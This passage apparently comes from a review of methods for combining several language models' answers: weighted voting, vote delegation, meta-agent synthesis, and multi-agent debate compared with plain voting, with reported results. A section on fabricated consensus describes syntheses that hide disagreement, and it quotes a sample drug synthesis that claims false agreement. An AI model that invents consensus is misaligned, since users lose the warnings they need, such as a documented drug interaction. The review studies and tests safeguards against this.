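
### Estimating weights without an answer key

Optimal Weight requires knowing each adviser's accuracy, which has to be measured on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, which uses only the advisers' answers to many questions.

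The name refers to a method for human crowds called surprising popularity, which chooses the answer that is more popular than people's own answers would predict. It can find the truth when most people share a misconception. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of this kind of bias, and in their simulations the method did worse than a plain vote. Their inverse version calculates the expected votes differently. It predicts adviser i's answer from adviser j's by estimating how often i would choose each option if j had given a different answer. It then subtracts each option's expected votes from its actual votes and returns the option with the largest difference.

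With two options in random order, this procedure amounts to a weighted vote. If cᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which advisers i and j agree, the weight of adviser j is

wⱼ = 1 + the average of (2cᵢⱼ − 1) over the other advisers i

Advisers who usually agree with the others get more weight. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two advisers are always right and two guess at random. The two reliable advisers always agree, while every other pair agrees half the time, so each reliable adviser gets a weight of 4/3 and each guesser gets 1. If both guessers choose the wrong answer, a plain vote is tied, but the weighted vote favours the right one by 2.67 to 2.

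These weights favor the more accurate advisers only modestly. As long as the advisers are independent and better than chance, every weight lies between 1 and 2, so one adviser can never outvote two. In the panel with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 1.32, 1.24 and 1.24, and the two weaker advisers still outvote the stronger one.

To favor the more accurate advisers more strongly, Ai and colleagues estimate each adviser's accuracy from how often the advisers agree, then use the estimates in Optimal Weight. In this panel, the strong adviser agrees with each weaker one on 66% of questions, and the weaker ones agree with each other on 58%. If their errors are independent and all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 70% and 70%. A simpler version provisionally treats the answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity as correct and counts how often each adviser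 matches them.

Ai and colleagues tested the methods on a panel of four models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The first task, UltraFeedback, was to predict which of two responses an existing set of preference labels rated higher. The second, MMLU, was a test of academic knowledge with four options, and the third, ARMMAN, was to predict which women would drop out of a maternal health programme run by telephone. Both ways of estimating the accuracies gave the same results:

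| Task | Plain vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a plain vote are consistent but small, and on MMLU the best single model still beats them. But a developer without an answer key would not know which model is best, so the methods are most useful where known answers are scarce. They also help more when the panel includes weak models. Across 16 panels and three tasks, the version that fitted accuracies to the agreement rates beat a plain vote in 47 of 48 cases, and the largest gain by any of the methods was 14.2 percentage points.

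Shared errors are the main risk. Two models that make the same mistakes agree more often, so both methods can give them extra weight. Ai and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem with eight models, two from each of four families. Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies still beat a plain vote by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. This does not show that the methods can handle a panel in which most models learned the same false claim, since the models' answers alone could not reveal it.

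### Passing votes on

A count also discards the advisers' reasoning. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, use some of that reasoning to redistribute uncertain votes. They drew 128 samples per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A unanimous group keeps its whole vote, but one that splits 5 to 3 keeps about 65%. The program passes the rest to other groups, giving more to those whose written reasoning is similar. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest in the same way, until all the votes have settled on answers.

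Delegation can overturn a majority. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong option and six chose the right one, but enough weight moved to the minority for the right answer to win. Across the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a plain vote. On the 8,099 questions where the groups were not close to unanimous, delegation corrected 366 of the plain vote's mistakes and replaced 185 of its right answers with wrong ones.

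Delegation also relies on a kind of confidence, so its success seems to conflict with Althoubi's results. The size of the tests may explain the difference. A gain of 1.5 percentage points is about three questions on GPQA Diamond, too few to distinguish from chance. Sakai and colleagues also measured uncertainty from 128 samples, while Althoubi used eight. The gain is modest for so much computing, and better voting could not have added much more. Even a perfect method of choosing among the 16 groups' answers would have been right only 44.7% of the time.

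### Numbers and long texts

Numerical estimates rarely match, so a program usually averages them. If three advisers estimate a person's weight at 70, 72 and 150 kilograms, the mean is about 97 and the median, the middle value, is 72. One bad estimate can change the mean a lot but has little effect on the median. In the experiments by Talebirad and colleagues, the median was consistently better than the mean.

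Averaging is closely related to voting. As Talebirad and colleagues explain, the median is the number with the smallest total distance from all the estimates, and the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance. If the distance between two answers is 0 when they match and 1 when they do not, the answer with the most votes is likewise the one with the smallest total distance from all the answers.

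Unlike a vote, an average can produce an answer that no adviser would accept. If two advisers recommend a 5 mg dose of a drug and two recommend 50 mg, the mean and the median are both 27.5 mg. A program should therefore check whether the estimates form separate clusters before averaging them.

Long texts are harder to vote on because no two are the same. One option is to group them by meaning. In semantic entropy, a method Sakai and colleagues describe, a language model checks whether two answers mean the same thing, and the program counts the resulting groups. This works for short factual answers, but two pages of advice may agree on one point and disagree on another, so they have no single correct grouping. Another option, Universal Self-Consistency, replaces the count with a language model's judgement of which answer is most coherent. Ai and colleagues leave open which weights are best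 for open-ended answers.

A program can still extract one verdict from each text and count the verdicts as votes, but it must also select what to show with the result. If it shows a text from the winning side, the user may assume that most of the advisers support everything in it, although the vote covered only the verdict.

### What the user receives

In the drug case, three of the five advisers wrongly say that the combination is safe, so a plain vote produces "yes". Reporting the count as well, as in "yes, 3 of 5", is better because it shows the user how narrow the vote was. But neither answer includes the documented interaction that one of the dissenting advisers named.

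A weighted vote could correct the answer. If the adviser who named the interaction is right 90% of the time and the other four 70%, the two "no" votes have a total weight of 3.04 and the three "yes" votes 2.54. The program would return "no", but a user who read "no, 2 of 5" might well think it had malfunctioned. It would be clearer to show the estimated probability that "no" is correct, which is 62% if the advisers' errors are independent.

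### Do people trust a vote more than one model?

People seem to think more highly of a prediction when they learn that several algorithms produced it. Xue, Puntoni and Mellers (2024) tested this in ten experiments in *Wisdom Of The Algorithmic Crowd*. In one, 91 participants imagined predicting whether it would rain on their wedding day and rated the average prediction of ten "AI experts" as more accurate than that of one of the ten chosen at random. In another, 89 participants imagined predicting their risk of heart disease and rated the average of ten AI experts above both a single AI expert and a single human expert. Participants also preferred an automated financial adviser more strongly when its description mentioned ten algorithms instead of one.

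Their reasons were partly mistaken. Xue and colleagues explained the difference between noise (random error) and bias (error in a consistent direction) to 799 participants, who then judged either a single algorithm or the average of several. Averaging reduces noise even if all the algorithms learned from the same data, but it reduces bias only if they learned from different data. Participants recognised the reduction in bias but not the reduction in noise. In a later abstract covering thirteen experiments, Xue and colleagues again attribute people's preferences to a mistaken belief that combining algorithms mainly reduces bias. Users with this belief could easily overestimate self-consistency, which reduces only noise.

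These experiments mostly measured opinions and preferences, not reliance. Taudien, Schiffels and colleagues (2024), in *One Versus Many*, measured how far people moved towards the advice they received. For numerical answers, researchers usually calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

According to the abstract of an experiment by Taudien and colleagues, all 192 participants received a combined prediction, and some also saw the individual predictions behind it. Those who saw the individual predictions gave the combined one more weight. A weight of 0.5 means moving halfway towards the advice, for example from 100 to 150 after being advised 200. Tsuchiya and Baba cite the experiment as a comparison of ensemble and single-model predictions, which does not match the abstract. Taudien and colleagues link the result to naive diversification,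 a tendency to divide one's trust or money evenly among the options shown. If that is the cause, showing more predictions could increase reliance even when they add no new information.

The source of a second opinion matters too. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants were less likely to follow an AI's incorrect recommendation if they also saw a second opinion, unless that opinion supposedly came from another AI and mostly agreed with the first.

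None of these experiments tested whether people follow the same answer more often when they are told that language models chose it by vote. The ratings that Xue and colleagues collected suggest that people would. Their participants responded to a description of how the prediction was made, so a label such as "chosen by five AI models" could raise trust even when the vote is no more accurate than the best single model.

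## Having another model write a synthesis

Unlike a vote, a synthesis can combine a verdict from one answer, a warning from another and a figure from a third. It can also omit any of these, or add something that no adviser wrote.

### What the meta-agent receives and does

In the simplest design, the meta-agent receives a single prompt containing the user's question, the panel's answers and an instruction to combine them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, ask the model for one high-quality response, warn it that some of the answers may be biased or wrong, and tell it not to simply copy them. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, use a similar prompt for mathematics problems, but add that all of the proposed solutions may be wrong. Neither prompt includes an instruction to tell the user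 where the answers disagree.

The meta-agent can return one answer unchanged, merge parts of several, or use them as notes for an answer of its own. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) varies the method by task. For short or multiple-choice answers, its meta-agent compares the advisers' reasoning and picks one answer. For open-ended questions it writes a merged text, and for puzzles with fixed rules it checks the proposals against the rules. The four advisers are one model working in four different ways. Giving the meta-agent more answers does not always help. Leaving out the advisers that did not suit a subject cut token use by up to 85% and improved accuracy.

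Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, divide the synthesis into two steps. An analyst model reads the answers and writes notes on their claims, agreements, conflicts, calculations and sources. In a second call, the same model writes the final text from the notes, without seeing the original answers. Because the program saves the notes, a developer can check whether a missing detail was lost during the analysis or the writing.

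### Mixture-of-Agents

Much of the later research starts from Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues proposed. It arranges models in layers, and those in the first layer answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives all these answers and writes a new one, and this repeats until a single model writes the final text. The standard version used six openly available models in three layers.

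Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests. An evaluator built on GPT-4 compared each response with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the scoring corrected for a preference for longer text. Mixture-of-Agents won 65.1% of its comparisons, while GPT-4o, then a leading model, won 57.5%. These scores reflect the evaluator's preferences and don't measure how often the responses were correct.

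In a two-layer version, the win rate was 47.8% when the meta-agent read one answer, 56.7% when it read six answers from the same model, and 61.3% when it read answers from six different models. A good adviser was not always a good meta-agent, so developers have to test models for this role separately. Llama 3 70B was among the most useful advisers, but when it wrote the synthesis the win rate was only 45.0%, compared with 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B.

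### Picking one answer or merging several

Wang and colleagues also had the meta-agent pick the best of the six answers instead of writing a new one, and the written syntheses did clearly better. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) found the opposite. On 42 tasks, model judges compared several kinds of output with an answer from Claude Opus alone. Answers that a judge had picked from a mixed panel had a win rate of 0.81, where 0.5 means level with Claude Opus. Syntheses had a win rate of 0.18, and the judges did not prefer the synthesis to the single model's answer on any of the 42 tasks.

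Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the value of picking with a simple model. Let M be the average quality of the panel's answers, O the average quality of the best answer to each question, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

Q = sO + (1 − s)M

A mixed panel beats the best single model, whose quality is B, only if s is greater than

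s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

If the panel's answers average 70 points, the best answer to each question averages 90 and the best single model averages 80, s* is 0.5. The selector then has to capture more than half of the possible 20-point gain over the panel's average to beat the best model alone. Maryanskyy and colleagues treat a synthesis as having a skill of about zero, because it blends good answers with bad ones. This assumption leaves out the appeal of synthesis, which is that the result may be better than any of the inputs.

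Their result is also partly circular, since an answer picked by one model judge is likely to score highly with similar judges later. When judges that weren't used in the selection scored the outputs, the effects were in the same direction but 53% to 67% smaller.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with newer models falls between these two results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered 100 research questions without using search, and Grok 4.6 combined their answers in the two steps described above. DeepSeek Flash scored the individual answers and the syntheses against a detailed checklist for each question. The synthesis scored 70.98, well above GPT (64.81) and Gemini (62.65) but about the same as Claude (70.52). The 95% interval for its lead over Claude ran from −0.69 to 1.61 points. Picking the highest-scoring of the three answers each time would have given 72.35, but that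 requires knowing the scores in advance.

The whole procedure produced about 70,000 tokens per question, compared with 24,000 for Claude alone, so a developer who knew that Claude was the best of the three would have used nearly three times as many tokens for no clear gain. The synthesis was more useful as protection against choosing the wrong model. Grok scored only 50.19 when it answered alone, but it matched the best of the three when it could read all their answers.

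### Using the advisers' past results

A weighted vote counts the votes of more accurate advisers more heavily. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to synthesis by including the advisers' track records in the prompt for the meta-agent, the model that writes the synthesis.

To build the records, a group of language models grades each adviser's answers to a series of questions. Each grader gives a score from −100 to 100 and a margin of uncertainty. The program averages the graders' scores and updates a running average for each adviser and type of task. After round j,

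new average = (1 − 1/j) × old average + (1/j) × latest score

For each new question, the meta-agent receives the advisers' answers, their average scores and margins, and an instruction to consider past performance. The prompt for one materials science question listed average scores of 85.89 for ChatGPT, 72.14 for Llama and 67.26 for Gemini.

The meta-agent seems to use these numbers, although nothing forces it to apply them consistently. When the records came from a single round of grading, its syntheses were worse than the average single model's answers, and they improved with more rounds. The quality of the records mattered more than the strength of the meta-agent.

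Yao and colleagues compared Roundtable Policy with voting, debate and Mixture-of-Agents on two tests. One contained science questions in nine areas, and the other asked for short research proposals. The gains in the table are average improvements over the single models:

| Method | Gain, questions | Tokens per task | Gain, proposals | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 5,360 | 11.0% | 6,950 |
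| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 | 2.4% | 6,260 |
| Weighted vote | 3.7% | 4,830 | 2.8% | 6,260 |
| Debate | 11.0% | 14,510 | 5.1% | 18,880 |
| Debate with confidence scores | 11.4% | 14,620 | 8.9% | 18,970 |
| Debate with a judge | 11.1% | 15,020 | 6.2% | 19,460 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 15,310 | 9.3% | 19,750 |

Roundtable Policy used slightly more tokens than a vote and produced more than twice the gain. It used about a third as many tokens as debate or Mixture-of-Agents. These token counts appear to leave out the tokens needed to build the records.

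Roundtable Policy's lead over the more expensive methods is much less certain. In mathematics, its best subject, it scored 94.80 ± 1.01 and debate with confidence scores reached 93.18 ± 1.55, so the intervals overlap. On the creativity of the proposals' background sections, Roundtable Policy scored 90.25 ± 3.95 and Mixture-of-Agents scored 89.98 ± 3.90. Yao and colleagues call Roundtable Policy, Mixture-of-Agents and the debate methods comparable on the science questions. The margins also appear to be the uncertainty that the graders stated. If so, they do not show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the experiment.

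Roundtable Policy scored 1.4 to 6.2 points higher than the best single model in each of eight areas. In biology, it scored lower than eight of the nine single models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to disagreement and shared errors among the advisers.

The same kind of committee that built the records also graded the final texts, so Yao and colleagues had four small models grade them again. Roundtable Policy still came first or second each time. However, the original graders hardly agreed on the proposals, where their rankings correlated at 0.15 to 0.26, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 on the science questions. The lead on proposals is therefore weak evidence of better writing.

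Giving the model that writes the synthesis accurate records of its advisers' performance does not always improve its answers. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) told this model, the meta-agent, how accurate each of its five advisers was. Its accuracy rose from about 40% to 45% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but fell by about three percentage points on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Developers should therefore test the meta-agent with and without the records.

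### What sways a meta-agent

The order of the answers can affect the result. Zhang and colleagues gave their meta-agent the same five advisers' answers in two orders, from the least accurate adviser to the most accurate and the reverse. The meta-agent was more accurate when the most accurate adviser came last, by 2.4 percentage points on competition mathematics, 1.4 on CLadder and 2.1 on MMLU-Pro. This is probably because language models tend to give more attention to later parts of a long prompt. When the prompt also stated each adviser's accuracy, order made no difference on MMLU-Pro but still affected accuracy on the other two tests.

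This bias does not appear in every task. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested two models on a very different task, summarising 500 to 1,000 public comments, and found no consistent relation between a comment's position in the list and how well the summary represented it. A panel has far fewer answers, so shuffling them for each question is an easy precaution. Shuffling also makes experiments easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues always put the answer from Claude, the strongest adviser, last, so the order may have helped their synthesis.

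Evidence that models favour longer answers and the style of their own model family comes mainly from models that judge answers rather than merge them. Maryanskyy and colleagues cite research in which model judges favoured longer answers and their own answers, and Zhang and colleagues warn of bias when a judge assesses closely related models. A meta-agent that picks a winner does the same job as these judges, so it probably has the same biases. In a meta-agent that writes a merged text, the biases could be harder to see, because it could take more material from a long answer or from one written in a familiar style.

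Removing the advisers' names from the prompt reduces the risk of favouritism but does not eliminate it. Wu and colleagues labelled the answers A, B and C but left the texts unchanged, including any phrases that could identify the model. They also used a meta-agent from a company with no model on the panel, which reduces the risk further.

### Whether a correct minority answer survives

When most of the advisers are wrong, a meta-agent could notice that the minority's reasoning is better, but it may also follow the majority.

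*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked separately at the questions on which the majority was wrong and a minority was right. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a model asked to judge the answers chose the right one in only 6.7% of these cases, while a more structured procedure, which examined the evidence separating the competing answers, chose it in 65.4%. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the plain judge reached 72.7% and the structured procedure 81.8%. The risk of losing a correct minority answer therefore varies greatly with the task and the procedure. The plain judge also rejected about one in ten correct majorities on GSM8K, so it was not simply following the larger group.

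Training can make a model better at synthesis. Zhao and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sets of eight solutions that it had written to problems from four mathematics competitions. A single solution was right 33.0% of the time on average, and a majority vote 42.4%. Simply asking the model to combine the solutions did slightly worse than the vote, at 41.5%. The researchers then trained the model on other problems, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct, and its accuracy rose to 46.5%. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 54.7% of the problems, so the trained model still got many problems wrong when it had been given a correct solution.

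Training the model only on cases where the majority answer was wrong hardly improved it. Results were best when the researchers kept all of those cases and added a smaller number where the majority was right, presumably because the model also had to learn when to accept the majority. The trained model's advantage over voting was largest when the eight solutions disagreed most.

These studies concern questions with one short answer. In a long text, a synthesis can reach the right conclusion and still leave out something important that only one adviser wrote. Wu and colleagues measured this by counting how many checklist points from the three answers also appeared in the synthesis:

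| Advisers who covered the point | Kept by the two-step synthesis | Kept by a one-step synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |

The synthesis almost always kept a point that all the advisers made, but it kept a point that only one adviser made about half the time. The checklist said a good answer should contain every point counted here, so most of these omissions made the synthesis worse. A few were deliberate. On a question about insurance for journalists, the analyst model refused to rank companies because none of the advisers had compared the policies' wording, and the synthesis lost marks for leaving out the ranking.

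The two-step method kept more of these points, but the notes may not be the reason. It also used about three times as many output tokens to combine the answers, and the company's system reported a different version label for Grok on 32 of the one-step answers. On the 68 questions where the labels matched, the one-step synthesis scored 1.69 points higher overall.

### Checking a synthesis for invented agreement

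A synthesis that falsely reports consensus is worse than one that omits something, because the text left after an omission is still accurate. A model that must combine incompatible positions into one recommendation may hide the conflict behind general phrases that sound acceptable to everyone.

*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system built to catch this before the user sees the text. The researchers simulated a crisis committee of language models that debated how to spend a fixed budget. They introduced problems such as conflicting sensor readings to create deadlocks. Another model then wrote up the outcome.

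Their system, the Active Provenance Gate, measures what they call provenance fidelity, the share of sentences in the synthesis that follow from the debate record:

PF = supported sentences / all sentences

The record includes the public transcript and the documents that the members retrieved. The gate works as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Flash writes a synthesis.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each sentence against the record and lists those that do not follow from it.
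3. If fidelity is at least 0.95, the system publishes the text. Otherwise it tells the writing model to remove or neutralise the unsupported sentences and try again.
4. If no draft passes within the limit of three attempts, the system publishes a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

A 20-sentence text with one unsupported sentence has a fidelity of 0.95, which just meets the threshold. In any shorter text, every sentence must have support.

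Masłowski and Chudziak report 90 runs, divided by how severe the conflict was:

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity before repair | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average fidelity after repair | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Runs that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

Repair at least doubled average fidelity, but about two sentences in five still had no support. The system therefore kept most of the unsupported text from the user by blocking it rather than correcting it. Even when conflict was low, it published a synthesis in only 40% of runs.

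The results depended heavily on which model checked the syntheses. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average fidelity score of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of those describing irreconcilable conflicts.

These figures do not show how often ordinary syntheses contain false agreement. The prompt pushed the writing model towards consensus and gave it no option to report that there was none. Masłowski and Chudziak chose this to imitate decisions under time pressure, but it makes a false compromise much more likely. They did not test the simplest remedy, telling the writing model that it may report a disagreement, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires a gate.

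A synthesis can also have low fidelity without fabricating consensus. For example, it may include an introductory sentence or a new recommendation that the record doesn't support. This could help explain why the first drafts had lower fidelity under low conflict than under high conflict. If false agreement were the main reason for low scores, fidelity should be lower under high conflict.

The model that scored the drafts also told the writing model which sentences to change, so scores would tend to rise even if the scoring model's judgements were wrong. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity and say that comparison with human annotations is still needed.

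### Do people prefer an honest report of disagreement?

Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people the records of two debates, each with an ordinary synthesis and a report from the gated system. Two thirds found the ordinary synthesis more fluent and diplomatic. For the debate that ended in deadlock, 75.8% judged the gated system's divergence report more faithful to the evidence than the synthesis. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be between 59% and 87%.

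In the deadlock case, trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 for the divergence report and 2.45 for the ordinary synthesis, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0039). In the other debate, about energy allocation, trust in the two texts was similar. The result suggests that people may trust an open report of deadlock more than a false compromise, but it does not show that the gate raises trust in general.

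The participants could also recognise the false compromise because they had the debate record. A user who receives only a synthesis has nothing to compare it with. The effect of longer explanations on people's confidence suggests that such a user might well choose the more fluent text.

The 33 participants were a convenience sample, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects. They rated the texts but made no decisions based on them, so the study gives no direct evidence about reliance. The paper's abstract states that over 75% preferred a report that openly admitted failure, but the 75.8% in the results concerns faithfulness, and a person can find a report faithful and still prefer a recommendation.

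### Two syntheses of the drug example

In the drug case, where only one of the five advisers names the documented interaction, a meta-agent might write:

"The advisers broadly agree that most people can take these drugs together. Individual circumstances vary, so you may want to ask a pharmacist if you have concerns."

This is fabricated consensus. The panel split 3 to 2, so a gate like Masłowski and Chudziak's should reject the first sentence. The suggestion to ask a pharmacist sounds careful, but the user does not learn that there is a specific reason to ask.

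The meta-agent could repair that sentence by writing "Three of the five advisers consider the combination safe." The new sentence is accurate, so the text could pass the gate, but the user would still know nothing about the interaction. Provenance fidelity detects unsupported statements but not omissions. A developer would need a second check that lists the important claims in the advisers' answers and looks for each one in the synthesis.

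A better synthesis would be:

"Three advisers say the combination is safe and two say it is not. One of those two names a documented interaction between the drugs, which the other four do not mention. A doctor or pharmacist should check this before you take them together."

The meta-agent can write this without determining which side is right. It only has to detect that one adviser has raised a specific danger that the others have not addressed. It also attributes the claim to that adviser instead of stating it as fact, because language models sometimes invent such details. If the product shows the full answers beside the synthesis, the user can read what that adviser wrote and show it to the pharmacist.

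## Letting the models debate until they agree

In a multi-agent debate, the advisers read each other's answers and can revise their own, whereas a meta-agent reads the panel's answers once and the advisers never see what the others wrote. An adviser that made an arithmetic mistake can find the correct working in another answer and fix its own before the vote. It can also abandon a correct answer because four others disagree with it. Debate improves the result only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

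### From first answers to a decision

In the usual design, each adviser first answers alone. The program then adds the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, to each adviser's prompt and asks it to answer again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until enough advisers agree.

Most of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed let every adviser read every other adviser's full text, while about one in ten passes on summaries to save tokens. The advisers may revise all at once or take turns. When they take turns, an early speaker can influence everyone after it, yet researchers rarely control for the order. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), speaking order affected accuracy more than temperature or anonymity did, although the effect was small on five of the datasets. What the advisers could read mattered more than speaking order, and on one test, accuracy was 83.6%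 when they saw the full record of earlier rounds and 78.8% when they did not.

A debate that ends in agreement needs a threshold for how many advisers must agree. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared three thresholds: more than half of the advisers, more than 66%, and all of them (three, four and five advisers on a panel of five). Some panels never reach the threshold, so the program also needs a limit on the number of rounds and a fallback, such as a vote on the last answers or a decision by a separate judge model. About 4% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' review try for a collective decision first and call a judge only after a tie or a failure to agree.

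Of the 151 designs in the review, 97 specify how the panel reaches its final answer:

| Rule | Share of the 97 designs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus | 20.6% |
| A judge weighs the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scores or rankings | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

Debating until everyone agrees is therefore less than half as common as debating and then voting.

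### Why debate may leave accuracy level

Since most debates end in a vote, a developer could skip the debate and hold the vote on the models' first answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically that the debate itself should add nothing on average.

They represent an adviser's belief by one positive number for each possible answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an adviser's numbers are 6 for the right one and 4 for the wrong one. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. To answer, the adviser draws a pair of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer according to them. Its overall probability of giving the right answer is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. The total, 10, determines how firmly it holds the belief.

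In each round, the adviser reads the previous answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's number for every adviser that gave it. If four of five answers were right, its belief in the right answer rises from 6/10 to (6 + 4) / (10 + 5), or 0.67. If only two were right, it falls to 8/15, or 0.53.

Now suppose that all five advisers start with the same belief. On average three of their five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6, exactly where it began. More generally, let p be the current belief, A the total of the numbers and n the number of answers read. The expected number of right answers is np, and

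expected new belief = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has an average change of zero in each round. Some debates lead the advisers to the truth and others lead them away from it, but in this model debate moves them neither closer nor further away on average.

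The first of the result's two assumptions is that each adviser has the same belief, on average, as the advisers it reads. This is true of identical models that all read one another, but not of a weak model in a panel of stronger ones, which should improve. Choi and colleagues extend the argument to mixed panels, in which a collective measure of belief stays level even though individual beliefs change.

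The theorem's more doubtful assumption is that every answer counts equally, whatever reasons come with it. This makes a valid proof no more persuasive than a flawed one, although debate is meant to let good reasons win. Debate may therefore still help, but the theorem shows that it does so only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

The theorem also describes each adviser's chance of being right, not the accuracy of the panel's vote. Debate can make the vote less accurate without making the average adviser less accurate, because advisers that have read the same answers move in the same direction. Their errors become correlated, so a vote corrects fewer of them. In the example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round. If the advisers held their beliefs less firmly, with starting numbers of 0.6 and 0.4, the vote after one round would be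 right 64.6% of the time. In both cases, the average adviser is still right 60% of the time.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven tests, which included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. Each panel had five copies of one model, and the program took a vote after the debate. These are the average accuracies when every adviser read every other:

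| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds of debate | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The plain vote had the highest average accuracy for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Qwen's gap came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time, a single answer 81% and a two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, Qwen's debate averaged 73.4% and its vote 73.2%. Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 percentage points when arithmetic was excluded.

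With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates scored nearly the same on two tests. Giving the advisers different roles had mixed effects. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, and a vote scored 82.4%. On school mathematics, a panel with roles such as mathematician and lawyer scored 80.3% after debating and 93.7% with a vote alone.

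Choi and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary debate by making correct answers harder to abandon. As an upper limit, they locked an adviser's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%. No real system can do this, because it would have to know the correct answer, so they substituted the previous round's majority answer. In one version, advisers that agreed with the majority kept their answer. In the other, each adviser adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both versions raised two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, slightly below the plain vote. Both also favor the majority's answer, so they are unlikely to preserve a correct answer held by a minority.

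A debate may do better than a single answer because the advisers produce more answers, because they can revise them, or because they read other answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) isolated the effect of reading other answers. Each panel had ten advisers, all copies of the same small model, which answered in three rounds and then voted. In one condition, the advisers read one another's reasoning. In another, each saw only its own previous answer. In a third, each read solutions to unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, and from five difficult subjects in MMLU.

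| Model and test | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama were too small to rule out chance. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, mostly because each adviser had to read the reasoning of nine others. Bertalanič and Fortuna also counted a vote after each round, starting with the ten independent answers. When the advisers revised alone, later votes tended to be more accurate than that first one, and accuracy tended to rise from round to round. With debate, the trend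 differed between models.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard looks more like confusion than persuasion. Its advisers abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading the others, and they agreed with one another less than when they revised alone. The 350-token limit per turn may have contributed, since Bertalanič and Fortuna had to raise it on MMLU after many responses, especially Ministral's, broke the required format.

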